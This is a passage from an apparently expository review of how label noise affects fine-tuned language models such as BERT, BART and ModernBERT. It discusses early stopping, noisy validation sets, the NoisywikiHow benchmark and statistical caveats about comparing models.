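Zhu and colleagues studied noisy labels on whole texts rather than on words. They fine-tuned BERT-base on 108,000 AG-News stories in four categories and on about 21,000 IMDB film reviews labelled positive or negative. They reported peak accuracy, for which they used a noisy validation set, and final accuracy. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs. Each drop is relative to the same measure after training on clean labels.

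| Data and noise type | Noise rate | Peak accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) | Drop at peak | Drop at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, clean | 0% | 94.40 ± 0.13 | 94.07 ± 0.13 | – | – |
| AG-News, symmetric | 40% | 92.40 ± 0.25 | 84.48 ± 0.78 | 2.0 | 9.6 |
| AG-News, symmetric | 60% | 89.53 ± 0.75 | 61.61 ± 3.18 | 4.9 | 32.5 |
| AG-News, symmetric | 70% | 85.49 ± 0.76 | 43.78 ± 5.07 | 8.9 | 50.3 |
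| AG-News, single-flip | 20% | 93.80 ± 0.08 | 90.46 ± 0.37 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| AG-News, single-flip | 40% | 92.33 ± 0.35 | 76.06 ± 0.33 | 2.1 | 18.0 |
| AG-News, single-flip | 45% | 88.94 ± 0.92 | 64.74 ± 0.94 | 5.5 | 29.3 |
| IMDB, clean | 0% | 93.98 ± 0.15 | 94.03 ± 0.13 | – | – |
| IMDB, both types identical | 20% | 92.13 ± 0.21 | 86.34 ± 0.77 | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| IMDB, both types identical | 40% | 85.88 ± 2.78 | 65.05 ± 0.90 | 8.1 | 29.0 |
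| IMDB, both types identical | 45% | 80.12 ± 4.09 | 58.97 ± 1.26 | 13.9 | 35.1 |

Long training barely lowers accuracy when the labels are clean, but with noisy labels it lowers accuracy far more than the noise lowers peak accuracy. On AG-News with 60% symmetric noise, a model stopped in time is 28 points more accurate than one trained to the end.

All these noise rates are below the outvoting thresholds, which are 75% for symmetric noise on AG-News and 50% in the other cases. With unlimited data, the best classifier would therefore lose no accuracy. BERT's peak accuracy still falls, slowly at first and faster as the noise rate nears the threshold.

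Distance from the threshold predicts accuracy loss better than the noise rate does. The factor κ from the theory, which falls from 1 on clean labels to 0 at the threshold, is 0.2 both for AG-News with 60% symmetric noise and for IMDB with 40%. The final drops are similar, at 32.5 and 29.0 points, despite the different noise rates. The peak drops differ more, at 4.9 and 8.1 points. One likely reason is that AG-News has five times as many training texts, and a narrow lead for the correct label is more reliable in a larger sample.

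On AG-News with 40% label noise, peak accuracy is nearly the same under symmetric noise (92.4%) and single-flip noise (92.3%), but final accuracy is 84.5% under symmetric noise and 76.1% under single-flip noise. Because the peaks match, the gap in final accuracy isolates the effect of memorisation. Plausibly, memorised wrong labels pull a new text towards three different wrong classes under symmetric noise and partly cancel out, while under single-flip noise they all pull it towards the same wrong class.

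A classifier that gives each new text the recorded label of the most similar training text offers a baseline for how far accuracy could fall by the end of training. If that training text always belongs to the right category, the classifier's accuracy equals the share of correct labels, which is 60% with 40% noise. Fully trained BERT scores 24 points above this baseline on AG-News with 40% symmetric noise and 14 points above it with 70%, but only 4 to 6 points above it on IMDB. It therefore still uses general patterns as well as memorised labels, though only slightly on IMDB, which has two categories.

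None of these experiments went past a noise threshold, but Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) did in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, using a small network and the ten handwritten digits of MNIST. They replaced every training label with a randomly chosen wrong one, and test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The theory predicts this, since an image's true digit is the one label it never receives in training. The network's predictions still carried information about the true digit, because the network consistently avoided it.

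Special methods for noisy labels added little to early stopping. Zhu and colleagues tried four:

- passing BERT's output through the true noise transition matrix
- learning such a matrix during training
- training two networks that pick low-loss examples for each other
- label smoothing, which mixes each label with a small share of every other category

On AG-News with 40% symmetric noise, all four methods scored within 0.4 points of plain BERT. The largest gain, 4.0 points, came from using the true noise matrix with 45% single-flip noise, but a practitioner would seldom know that matrix. With 70% symmetric noise, the same method scored 1.6 points below plain BERT.

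### Why a noisy validation set nearly suffices

Under symmetric noise, accuracy on noisy validation labels increases linearly with true accuracy, so both should peak together. In *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, Toner and Storkey (2024) found that measurements on MNIST with 36% noise fell almost exactly on the predicted line.

The word "nearly" is needed because the line flattens as noise increases and a validation set is only a sample. The next table gives the sampling error, calculated from the validation set sizes (12,000 stories and 3,754 reviews) and the accuracies above. This is the typical gap between accuracy measured on a validation set of that size and accuracy on unlimited data with the same noise.

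| Data and noise rate | How large one point of true accuracy looks | How large the fall from peak to end looks | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, 40% symmetric | 0.47 points | 3.7 points | 0.45 points |
| AG-News, 60% symmetric | 0.20 | 5.6 | 0.44 |
| AG-News, 70% symmetric | 0.07 | 2.8 | 0.41 |
| IMDB, 20% | 0.60 | 3.5 | 0.70 |
| IMDB, 40% | 0.20 | 4.2 | 0.81 |
| IMDB, 45% | 0.10 | 2.1 | 0.81 |

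The collapse at the end of training is always much larger than the sampling error, so a noisy validation set will reveal it. At high noise rates, though, a one-point difference between two good checkpoints (saved versions of the model) can be smaller than the error. The table overstates this problem somewhat, because checkpoints scored on the same validation set share much of their error. Still, it fits Zhu and colleagues' results on IMDB, where using noisy rather than clean validation labels changed test accuracy by 0.1 points on average at 20% noise, but by 1.7 points at 40% and 1.8 points at 45%.

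Under single-flip noise, accuracy measured on the noisy labels is no longer a linear function of true accuracy. A correct prediction matches the recorded label with probability 1 − ε. A wrong prediction matches with probability ε if it names the category that receives the flips, and never if it names any other. Suppose ε is 40%. A model that is right 90% of the time and always errs towards that category scores 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%. A model that is right 93% of the time and errs only towards other categories scores 0.93 × 0.6, or 55.8%, so choosing between them by their scores on a noisy validation set would select the less accurate model.

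Toner and Storkey proved that this can happen with any noise except symmetric noise with a uniform rate below the threshold. They also found a real case with decision trees and 42% single-flip noise, where the tree size that looked best on noisy labels was 18% less accurate than the best available. Yet neural networks trained on the same data peaked on noisy and clean validation labels at almost the same time. Across ten noisy image datasets and six loss functions, noisy validation labels did as well as clean ones, within the spread between runs, in 93% of cases. Toner and Storkey say that their theory doesn't explain this success. One possible explanation is that checkpoints from a single training run make similar mistakes, unlike the two invented models above.

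Dawei Zhu, who led the 2022 study, restates its findings in his doctoral thesis, Zhu (2025), *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing*, and adds that a noisy validation set becomes unreliable when the label errors depend on the text. Hausa headlines labelled by keyword rules, on which BERT's losses were much larger, contain this kind of noise.

### Learning before memorising in later work

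Later studies agree that when labels are wrong at random, language models tend to learn the pattern before they memorise the errors. Merdjanovska and colleagues repeated the tagging experiment with the large version of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, training it for 100 epochs. After each epoch, they compared its output on the training sentences with both the noisy and the correct labels. With simulated errors, the model at first agreed more with the correct labels and memorised the noisy ones much later. With errors from real annotation, it fitted the noisy labels from the start.

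Merdjanovska and colleagues found tagging less robust than one would expect from the 0.9% figure. After ten epochs without early stopping, F1 was 94.0% with clean labels, 93.7% with 5.9% simulated noise, 88.9% with 17.9% and 72.4% with 41.3%. The simulated flips copied the rates at which real annotators mix up categories, which makes them harder to handle than symmetric flips. The researchers also counted noise by whole names rather than single words, so the noise rates in the two studies are not directly comparable.

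In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small decoders from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers. They replaced 5% of the answers with numbers that were wrong in every digit, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143, and tracked the first digit of each answer the model gave. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although its training data never included the correct answers to those sums. After step 5,000, it began to give the wrong answers from the training data instead, and it eventually reproduced nearly all of them.

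Even then, the model's intermediate layers often still favoured the correct answer. Du and colleagues applied the model's output layer to these layers to see which answer each one favoured. At layer 2, this gave the correct digit for about half of the memorised sums and the wrong digit for about a tenth. The wrong digit took over only at the last layer. Accuracy on new sums stayed close to perfect, whereas BERT's final accuracy on IMDB dropped by 7.7 points with 20% noise. The tasks differ as well as the noise rates, since addition follows an exact rule and film reviews don't. Du and colleagues caution that larger or pre-trained models might behave differently.

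*What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (2024) offers indirect evidence from larger language models. Across several fine-tuned models and reasoning tasks, accuracy on training examples before the model memorised them was almost equal to test accuracy. Accuracy before memorisation therefore indicates how well a model has learned the general pattern.

Neural networks do not always fit correct labels before wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 and a three-layer network on MNIST. In both cases, the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones in the earliest epochs. Liu and Lu attribute this to full-batch training, in which each update uses the entire training set, and to the larger correction that a wrong label can produce, as in the wikiHow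 example. Zhu and colleagues instead fine-tuned BERT in batches of 32 texts, starting from pre-trained weights that already suited language.

Early stopping isn't always necessary. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, with randomly labelled car photographs making up 20% of the training set. Small and shallow networks got worse at cats and dogs as they memorised the cars. Large, deep ones reached their best test accuracy after memorising every random label, and the result was similar when the random labels were on cat and dog photographs instead. For a simplified model, they proved that the outcome depends on the balance between the capacity used to learn the shared rule and the capacity used to fit the exceptions.

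Large size does not guarantee that a language model can safely train to the end. BERT has about 1,000 parameters per AG-News story and 5,000 per IMDB review, compared with about 100 per training example for the largest image networks. It still lost 9.6 points on AG-News with 40% symmetric noise, and 29 points on IMDB with the same share of wrong labels.

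## Seven models compared on imitated human errors

The experiments with random flips mostly used one model, BERT, so they can't show whether a different model would have lost less accuracy. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on the same noisy data, with errors built to resemble those of human annotators. BART was the most accurate model at noise rates up to 40% and RoBERTa at 60%, while XLNet lost the least accuracy between clean labels and 60% noise. Most of the gaps are around one point, though, so repeating the training could reverse several of them.

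### From 1.4 million steps to 89,143

In NoisywikiHow, the goal is more obvious from some steps than from others. "Take prescription weight loss medications" clearly belongs under "Losing Weight". "Talk about food differently" belongs there too, but few readers would guess that from the step alone. A model guessing at random among the 158 goals would be right 0.6% of the time.

Wu and colleagues downloaded 100,623 wikiHow articles and used the narrowest category of each article as the label for all its steps. They kept about one step in sixteen:

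| Stage | Steps left | Categories left |
|---|---|---|
| Download | 1,407,306 | 3,334 |
| Filters on the text | 777,135 | 3,334 |
| Only categories with more than 300 steps | 412,080 | 736 |
| Only categories that name an activity | 89,143 | 158 |

The text filters removed very short and very long steps, steps without a verb, and duplicates. They also removed entirely any step that appeared under two categories, because it had no single right answer. The last filter kept only steps that contained one of their article's keywords, the three to ten words that are frequent in that article and rare in others.

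Three graduate students then marked which of the 736 category names describe an event, such as "Losing Weight", rather than a topic, such as "Nutrition and Food Health". They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Nobody checked the labels of individual steps, so some of the "clean" labels may be doubtful even at a noise rate of 0%, where Wu and colleagues added no errors. Many steps are also vague when read alone, which probably explains why the best model got only 62% of the test steps right after clean training, although the right answer was among its five best guesses 87% of the time.

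The training set has 73,343 steps, and the validation and test sets have 7,900 each. The test set has 50 steps per category, however rare the category is in training. The 54 smallest categories supply 18% of the training steps and 34% of the test steps, so these categories have nearly twice the weight in the accuracy score that they have in training.

### How the wrong examples get in

Wu and colleagues imitated three reasons why annotators make mistakes, and assigned each category to one of them:

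| Imitated mistake | Categories | Training steps | Training steps per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing neighbouring sub-categories, such as "Starting a Business" and "Running a Business" | 68 | 39,674 | 583 |
| Lacking specialist knowledge, as with "Dog Grooming" | 36 | 20,413 | 567 |
| Lapses of attention, in the smallest categories | 54 | 13,256 | 245 |

Instead of flipping labels, Wu and colleagues kept the label and changed the text, in four steps:

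1. Turn every how-to step into a vector by averaging BART's embeddings of its verbs. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and similar words have similar lists.
2. Collect the candidates for replacement texts. These are the steps that passed the text filters but whose categories did not make it into the final 158, about 688,000 in all. For the 68 easily confused categories, only candidates from sub-categories under the same heading count.
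3. For each training step x, find the candidate whose vector is most similar. The similarity of this best match measures how hard the step is:

   s(x) = the highest value of cosine(v_x, v_x′) over all candidates x′,

   where v_x is the vector of x, and the cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction.
4. Within each of the three groups, rank the training steps from hardest to easiest. At a noise rate of 10%, replace the top 10% with their best matches and leave the labels alone.

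One of the errors this produced is "Place the bananas on a wire rack" with the label "Steaming Food". The step comes from "Food Preservation Techniques". Wu and colleagues don't print the steaming step it replaced, but it might have been "Place the fish on a steaming rack". The only verb in that step is "place". The banana step is among the candidates and has the same verb, so its vector is very similar, which gives the fish step a high difficulty score. "Steaming Food" is one of the 54 smallest categories, which have 13,256 training steps between them. If the fish step ranks among the 1,326 hardest of these, the banana step replaces it at every noise rate. If it ranks in the middle, the banana step replaces it only at 60%.

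A step about bananas can be matched with one about fish because the method compares only verbs. Any two steps whose only verb is "place" match perfectly if the embeddings are fixed word vectors, whereas the nouns have some influence if the embeddings depend on context. It is unclear from the description of the method which kind it uses.

Because of the ranking, raising the noise rate also changes the kind of noise. The errors at 60% include all those at 10%, plus others whose replacement texts are progressively worse matches, so the average error should be easier to recognise at 60% than at 10%. The noise rate is fixed per group rather than per category, so a category full of hard steps may have an error rate far above the nominal one.

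More importantly, the true category of a replacement text lies outside the 158. Wu and colleagues say only that it may do so, but their definition of the candidates excludes every step in the final dataset. Ordinary annotation mistakes, such as the earlier mix-up of skin and hair steps, stay within the 158, so a model can learn the wrong label in place of the right one. The test set contains no steps from "Food Preservation Techniques", so the banana error can't cause test mistakes on that category. It can still do harm, because it removes a genuine steaming step and may lead the model to assign test steps from some other cooking category to "Steaming Food".

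This makes NoisywikiHow's errors milder than one would expect from their number. At a noise rate of 60%, about 44,000 of the 73,343 training examples are wrong. The smallest categories have an average of 98 correct examples each, alongside 147 wrong ones, yet the models keep about four-fifths of the accuracy they reach when trained without noise. A program, not annotators, chose every error, although Wu and colleagues call this real-world noise.

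At an overall noise rate of 10%, BART scored 60.28% with errors in all three groups of categories. With the same rate of errors confined to one group, it scored 60.14% for the easily confused categories, 59.65% for the specialist ones and 57.99% for the smallest ones. If the 10% is a share of the whole training set, as the accompanying explanation implies, the errors replaced 55% of the steps in the smallest categories but only 18% of those in the easily confused ones. The lower score for the smallest categories therefore probably reflects a shortage of correct examples, and it isn't evidence that lapses of attention are harder to resist than confusion.

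### What the seven models scored

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the base-sized version of each model for ten epochs in batches of 64, or about 11,500 updates. The table gives the percentage of the 7,900 test steps for which each model's best guess was right, with the highest score in each column in bold.

| Model | 0% noise | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | **61.72** | **60.28** | **58.94** | **54.57** | 49.75 |
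| RoBERTa | 60.59 | 59.65 | 57.77 | 54.18 | **50.85** |
| BERT | 60.29 | 58.86 | 57.42 | 52.91 | 48.20 |
| GPT-2 | 59.84 | 58.35 | 57.00 | 52.71 | 48.25 |
| XLNet | 59.77 | 60.23 | 58.25 | 53.74 | 50.23 |
| T5 | 58.35 | 56.87 | 56.19 | 52.29 | 47.47 |
| ALBERT | 55.13 | 56.21 | 53.68 | 49.93 | 44.81 |

BART is the most accurate model at four of the five noise levels, which Wu and colleagues attribute to its denoising pre-training. It leads the next model by 1.13 points on clean labels but by only 0.05 points, or four test examples, at 10% noise. At 60% it falls to third place, 1.1 points behind RoBERTa. ALBERT is last at every noise level, trailing the next-lowest model by more than two points except at 10%, where it trails T5 by 0.66.

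Accuracy falls slightly faster as the noise increases. BART loses 1.4 points over the first 10 points of noise and 1.3 over the next 10, then about 2.2 points for every 10 points of noise up to 40% and about 2.4 from there to 60%. None of the seven models collapses the way BERT did on news stories when random flips approached the level at which the correct label is no longer the most common.

The models rank differently by accuracy drop. Most columns below show the drop from the clean score, where a negative number means the model did better with noise. The last column shows the drop from the score at 10% noise.

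| Model | Drop at 10% | Drop at 20% | Drop at 40% | Drop at 60% | Loss from 10% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | −0.46 | 1.52 | 6.03 | 9.54 | 10.00 |
| RoBERTa | 0.94 | 2.82 | 6.41 | 9.74 | 8.80 |
| ALBERT | −1.08 | 1.45 | 5.20 | 10.32 | 11.40 |
| T5 | 1.48 | 2.16 | 6.06 | 10.88 | 9.40 |
| GPT-2 | 1.49 | 2.84 | 7.13 | 11.59 | 10.10 |
| BART | 1.44 | 2.78 | 7.15 | 11.97 | 10.53 |
| BERT | 1.43 | 2.87 | 7.38 | 12.09 | 10.66 |

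BART is a good choice for datasets with up to 40% label noise, mainly because its accuracy starts out higher than the other models'. At 60% noise, it has the second-largest drop in accuracy. XLNet has the smallest drop at 60%, and ALBERT has the smallest at every lower rate, although ALBERT is the least accurate model in the comparison.

The comparison changes little if the loss is measured as a share of clean accuracy. At 60% noise, XLNet and RoBERTa keep 84% of their clean accuracy and the other five models keep 80% or 81%. The share of test steps with the right answer among the model's five best guesses also falls least for XLNet (5.8 points) and most for BART (8.1) and BERT (8.2). This agreement between measures is only modest support, because the scores come from the same fine-tuned models and test steps.

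### How much of the ranking is luck

For a model that is right with probability p on each of n test steps, the sampling error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is 0.56 percentage points for p = 0.5 and n = 7,900. Two models that take the same test share some of this luck, since an unusually easy set of steps helps both. What matters for the gap between them is how often one is right where the other is wrong. If that happens on 15% of the steps, the sampling error of the gap is about 0.44 points. If their mistakes were unrelated, it would be about 0.8. As a rule of thumb, a gap should be about twice its error before it counts as evidence, which here means 0.9 to 1.6 points.

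By this standard, ALBERT's large deficits are real, but BART's leads at 10%, 20% and 40% noise do not show that it is better than the other models. BART's lead of 1.13 points on clean labels and RoBERTa's lead of 1.10 points over BART at 60% noise are borderline.

A model's score also varies between training runs on the same data, because fine-tuning starts with random weights in the new classification layer and goes through the examples in random order. Researchers normally repeat the training several times and report the spread, but Wu and colleagues give one score for each model and noise rate, with no spread.

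The models' scores give some indication of how much results might vary between runs. ALBERT was 1.08 points more accurate with 10% of its training examples mislabelled than with none, and XLNet was 0.46 points more accurate. The simpler explanation is that the clean runs of these two models went worse than usual, though label errors can occasionally act as a mild regulariser.

If a model's measured clean accuracy is lower than its typical clean accuracy, all its drops are too small, because each is calculated from the clean score. If ALBERT's typical clean accuracy were 57% instead of 55.13%, its drop at 60% noise would be 12.2 points, the largest of the seven instead of the third smallest. If XLNet's clean accuracy were as high as its accuracy at 10% noise, its drop would be 10.0 points, and RoBERTa would have the smallest drop.

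This is why the last column of the table above leaves out the clean scores. In that column, RoBERTa loses least, XLNet is third and ALBERT loses most. The column has a similar weakness, since a lucky run at 10% noise would inflate the loss. But a ranking is not firm if changing the starting point moves a model from third place to last.

Other studies indicate how much accuracy varies between runs. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation of BERT's peak accuracy grew with the noise, from under 0.2 points with clean labels to about 4 on the noisiest film reviews. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) reports spreads of about 0.1 to 0.7 points for base-sized encoders trained on clean labels, depending on the task.

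The spread also depends on how many examples the model learns from. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a recent encoder on 2,818 short messages that called for decisions, such as which department should handle a request. Four runs with clean labels scored between 86.8% and 86.9%, but any two of these models gave different answers to 9.5% of the test questions on average. With a fifth of the data, two runs differed by 2.3 points. NoisywikiHow has about 460 training examples per category, but at 60% noise only about 190 of those are correctly labelled.

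If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points, which is a middling guess, the standard error of the difference between two accuracy drops is 1.2 to 1.5 points. This includes sampling error and the variation between runs in all four scores being compared. The difference would then have to be at least 2.4 points to mean much. The largest difference at 60% noise is 2.55 points, between XLNet and BERT, but these are the extremes of seven models, picked after the results were in, and chance alone tends to push extremes apart.

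The results best support a loose grouping, in which XLNet and RoBERTa probably lose somewhat less accuracy at high noise rates than BERT and BART do. The evidence for RoBERTa over BERT is a little stronger, because Tänzer and colleagues saw the same difference when they trained both models to tag names using data with randomly altered labels. Settling the other comparisons would take more runs. Five runs for each combination of the seven models and five noise rates would make 175.

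### Conditions that may favour particular models

Repeated runs would not remove every doubt, because some features of the experiment may suit one model better than another.

All seven models used the same training settings, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and ten epochs. This keeps the comparison simple, but the best settings for an 11-million-parameter ALBERT may not be the best for a T5 twenty times its size. Changing how the models are trained can matter as much as the choice of model. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues trained BART with LDAM, a loss function that makes the model separate rare categories from the others by a wider margin, and tuned its settings for each noise rate. Accuracy on clean labels rose from 61.72% to 64.25%, a gain larger than the gap between BART and XLNet, which came fifth on clean labels. At 60% noise, the gain was 1.0 point, about the same as the gap between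 BART and RoBERTa.

Unlike the other six models, T5 has to write out the category's name. Wu and colleagues used beam search, keeping the five most probable partial answers at each step, with a length setting because some names are long. This procedure doesn't prevent T5 from writing a name that isn't on the list. Its clean score of 58.35% may therefore reflect the output format as much as the model. The format affects T5's drop in accuracy less, since any handicap that is the same at every noise rate cancels out in the subtraction. But a wrong label also trains T5 differently, one word at a time, and the drop still includes that effect.

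Choosing each model's peak on clean validation data gives a generous estimate of its accuracy in practice. At 60% noise, the training set contains about 29,300 correct examples, and the validation set contains another 7,900. A team with that many reliable validation labels would do better to train on most of them. Peak accuracy also doesn't show how slowly a model memorises errors. Wu and colleagues report no final accuracies for the seven models, so their study doesn't show which one loses the least accuracy when trained for too long. *AlleNoise* (2024), a later benchmark with naturally occurring errors, is closer to practice because it leaves the errors in its validation data and scores the last checkpoint. However, it tests only one architecture, XLM-RoBERTa, so it can't rank models.

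The comparison may be biased for or against BART, because its embeddings determined which training steps counted as hard and which text replaced each of them. The other six models had no such influence. These errors may be unusually hard for BART to detect, since its own embeddings place each wrong text close to the original, and that would make its drop larger than it would be with neutral noise. But a wrong text that BART represents much like a genuine member of the category should pull its weights less far in a wrong direction, which would make the drop smaller. BART has the second-largest drop, which fits a handicap, but BERT had no part in choosing the errors and lost slightly more. Selecting the replacement texts with an unrelated model's embeddings would settle the question.

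### Later comparisons

More recent studies compare fewer models, and most flip labels at random. The newest encoder in these studies is ModernBERT, a redesign of BERT for speed and longer texts. Like BERT, it learns by predicting hidden words.

Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, fine-tuned the base versions of ModernBERT and RoBERTa to sort products from the Indian retailer Flipkart into 351 categories. They replaced some of the 12,300 training labels with other categories chosen at random and stopped training early. They measured macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

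| Noise rate | ModernBERT | RoBERTa | Drop of ModernBERT | Drop of RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0 | 81.7 | – | – |
| 10% | 68.4 | 67.4 | 11.6 | 14.3 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 20.7 |
| 50% | 41.8 | 40.9 | 38.2 | 40.8 |

The higher-scoring of the two models changes at each noise rate, and under noise the gap is always about one point. ModernBERT's score drops less at every noise rate, but it also started 1.7 points lower. Each cell again gives a single score with no spread, and the test set has only about 11 products per category. It is reasonable to conclude that the two models are equally vulnerable.

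Both fell much faster than any model on NoisywikiHow, where 20% noise lowered BART's score by less than three points. Flipkart has about 35 training examples per category, compared with 460 in NoisywikiHow, and its errors are real contradictions because the true category is always one of the options. The wrong labels also did more harm than leaving out those examples would have. With half the training data and no errors, ModernBERT scored 69.8 and RoBERTa 70.8, around ten points higher than with all the data and 20% noise.

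Gupta and colleagues also tested a system that does no fine-tuning. It gives Qwen3-32B, a large language model, a shortlist of categories and written rules, derived from the training labels, for telling similar categories apart. Its score fell from 76.7 with clean labels to 70.1 with 50% noise, by far the smallest drop in the study, but the same language model scores 65.5 with no training labels. The system depends less on the labels, which limits the harm from wrong ones and, here, also the benefit from correct ones.

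Khan and Misri provide a sharper contrast, between a pre-trained model and one with no pre-training. They built their encoder on ModernBERT-large, which has about 395 million parameters, and compared it with a logistic regression on word and letter counts that they trained on exactly the same noisy labels. A language model wrote all the messages and labels. The two classifiers were almost level with clean labels, at 86.9% and 85.9%, so their drops are easier to compare than those of most pairs of models:

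| Randomly wrong labels | ModernBERT-large | Word and letter counts | Drop of ModernBERT-large | Drop of word and letter counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86.7% | 82.8% | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 83.5% | 79.1% | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| 40% | 78.1% | 66.4% | 8.7 | 19.5 |

Each ModernBERT figure under noise comes from one run, but the spread between its clean runs is far too small to explain a gap of almost 11 points between the two classifiers' drops at 40% noise. That gap is also more than four times the largest difference between any two of the seven models on NoisywikiHow at 60% noise. Pre-training therefore seems to matter more than the choice of pre-trained model, though the two classifiers also differ greatly in size and design.

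To find out why one pre-trained model beats another, researchers need models that differ in one respect at a time. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* compares CamemBERTaV2, a French model with the DeBERTaV3 architecture, with a ModernBERT trained on the same text, so the training text cannot explain any gap between them. A second ModernBERT, trained on a different, more heavily filtered collection, scored within 0.6 points of the first on every task. All fine-tuning used clean labels.

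## Does denoising pre-training explain the ranking?

Wu and colleagues credit BART's lead to its pre-training, in which it learned to rebuild text that its developers had damaged in many different ways. They think this gave it "better denoising ability". Their scores offer little support for this. BART is 1.43 points ahead of BERT with clean labels and 1.55 points ahead at 60% noise, so nearly all of its advantage is present without any label noise.

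Experiments that change a model's pre-training are more informative, though none settles the question. Pre-training of some kind clearly helps in most of them. Extra masked pre-training on the task's own text also helps if fine-tuning stops early enough. No experiment seems to have compared a denoising objective with a different objective under label noise while holding everything else constant.

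### Pairs of models with different objectives

Denoising might produce a better language model overall, in which case BART would lead by a similar margin at every noise rate. The results of Lewis and colleagues on correctly labelled data fit this explanation, since models trained to fill gaps beat a plain left-to-right model by about four points. Denoising might instead help against wrong labels in particular, in which case BART's lead should grow as the noise increases.

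The table compares each of the other six models with BERT. A positive number in the last column means the model lost less accuracy to noise than BERT did.

| Model | Main differences from BERT | Lead over BERT, clean labels | Lead over BERT, 60% noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Rebuilds whole damaged texts; has a decoder; more training text | 1.43 | 1.55 | +0.12 |
| T5 | Fills in missing stretches; twice the size; some supervised pre-training | −1.94 | −0.73 | +1.21 |
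| RoBERTa | Same layout and masking; ten times the text; longer training | 0.30 | 2.65 | +2.35 |
| ALBERT | Masks words, but reuses one set of weights in every layer | −5.16 | −3.39 | +1.77 |
| XLNet | Predicts words in shuffled order, from undamaged text | −0.52 | 2.03 | +2.55 |
| GPT-2 | Predicts only the next word | −0.45 | 0.05 | +0.50 |

T5's results don't fit the denoising explanation well. Its objective is the closest to BART's, yet it was less accurate than BERT at every noise rate and trailed BART by 2.3 to 3.4 points. XLNet, which was not pre-trained on corrupted sentences, lost the least accuracy of the seven models. GPT-2, which also had no denoising objective, lost slightly less than BART and BERT. On average, the five models with a denoising objective lost 11.0 points between clean labels and 60% noise, and the two without one lost 10.6. Starting from 10% noise, which avoids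 the suspiciously low clean scores of ALBERT and XLNet, the average losses are 10.2 and 10.1 points.

The comparison of RoBERTa with BERT is the most useful because both are encoders that learned by predicting masked words, yet RoBERTa lost 2.35 points less. That gap is almost as large as the widest gap between any two of the seven models. If two models with the same objective can differ this much, a similar gap between models with different objectives is weak evidence that the objectives caused it.

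These changes are all imprecise, with a standard error of probably 1.2 to 1.5 points. BART's true change could be a benefit of a point or two, or a harm, rather than the measured 0.12. The scores are compatible with a modest protective effect of denoising but provide no evidence of one.

The other differences in the table could also hide such an effect. T5 is twice BERT's size and was trained on labelled tasks before fine-tuning. BART was trained at RoBERTa's scale, so its lead over BERT may come from the additional text. BART's lead over RoBERTa disappears by 60% noise.

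### With and without pre-training

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) found that pre-trained networks resisted corrupted labels better than networks trained from scratch, even where the two had about the same ordinary accuracy. These networks were image classifiers, pre-trained to classify labelled photographs. They were not trained to restore damaged inputs, so something other than denoising protected them.

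For language, the most direct comparison comes from Tänzer and colleagues, who fine-tuned pre-trained BERT and a randomly initialised version on the same noisy name-tagging data. With random starting weights, the settling phase disappeared, accuracy on the mislabelled words rose throughout training, and overall performance was lower.

They also counted how often each network forgot a training example, meaning that it classified the example correctly after one epoch and wrongly after the next. On the CoNLL03 news sentences, the pre-trained BERT forgot 3% of the examples at least once, and the one without pre-training forgot 10%. On JNLPBA, a set of biomedical texts, they forgot 17% and 26%. Both networks classified nearly every example correctly at some point, so the difference is in how consistently they retained what they had learned.

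This shows that BERT's settling phase depends on pre-training, but not that it depends on masking in particular. RoBERTa and DeBERTa also went through the settling phase, but they were pre-trained by masking too. Tänzer and colleagues tested no language model pre-trained with another objective, so GPT-2 might behave the same way.

Results on program code are similar. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to classify Java programs by which of 250 programming problems they solve, after altering some of the 45,000 training labels. Small networks trained from scratch were vulnerable to the errors, while large models pre-trained on code and text were highly robust. The two groups differ in both size and pre-training, so either or both could explain the gap.

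The study by Khan and Misri suggests how the protection might work. Their pre-trained encoder, ModernBERT-large, lost far less accuracy to random flips than a classifier that only counts words and letters. They also trained both classifiers on smaller sets of correct labels. Putting the two experiments side by side shows how many correct labels a noisy set is worth:

| Training labels | ModernBERT-large | Word and letter counts |
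|---|---|---|
| 281, all correct | 74.6% | 61.8% |
| 2,818, of which 40% wrong | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| 564, all correct | 79.8% | 71.3% |
| 987, all correct | 82.7% | 77.8% |
| 2,818, of which 20% wrong | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| 1,413, all correct | 84.8% | 81.8% |

With 40% of the labels wrong, the full set was as useful to either classifier as 281 to 564 correct labels. With 20% wrong, it was as useful as 987 to 1,413. The noise therefore removed about the same amount of information for both classifiers. ModernBERT-large lost less accuracy because it needs fewer labels. It was 21 points ahead with 143 correct labels and only 0.9 ahead with all 2,818.

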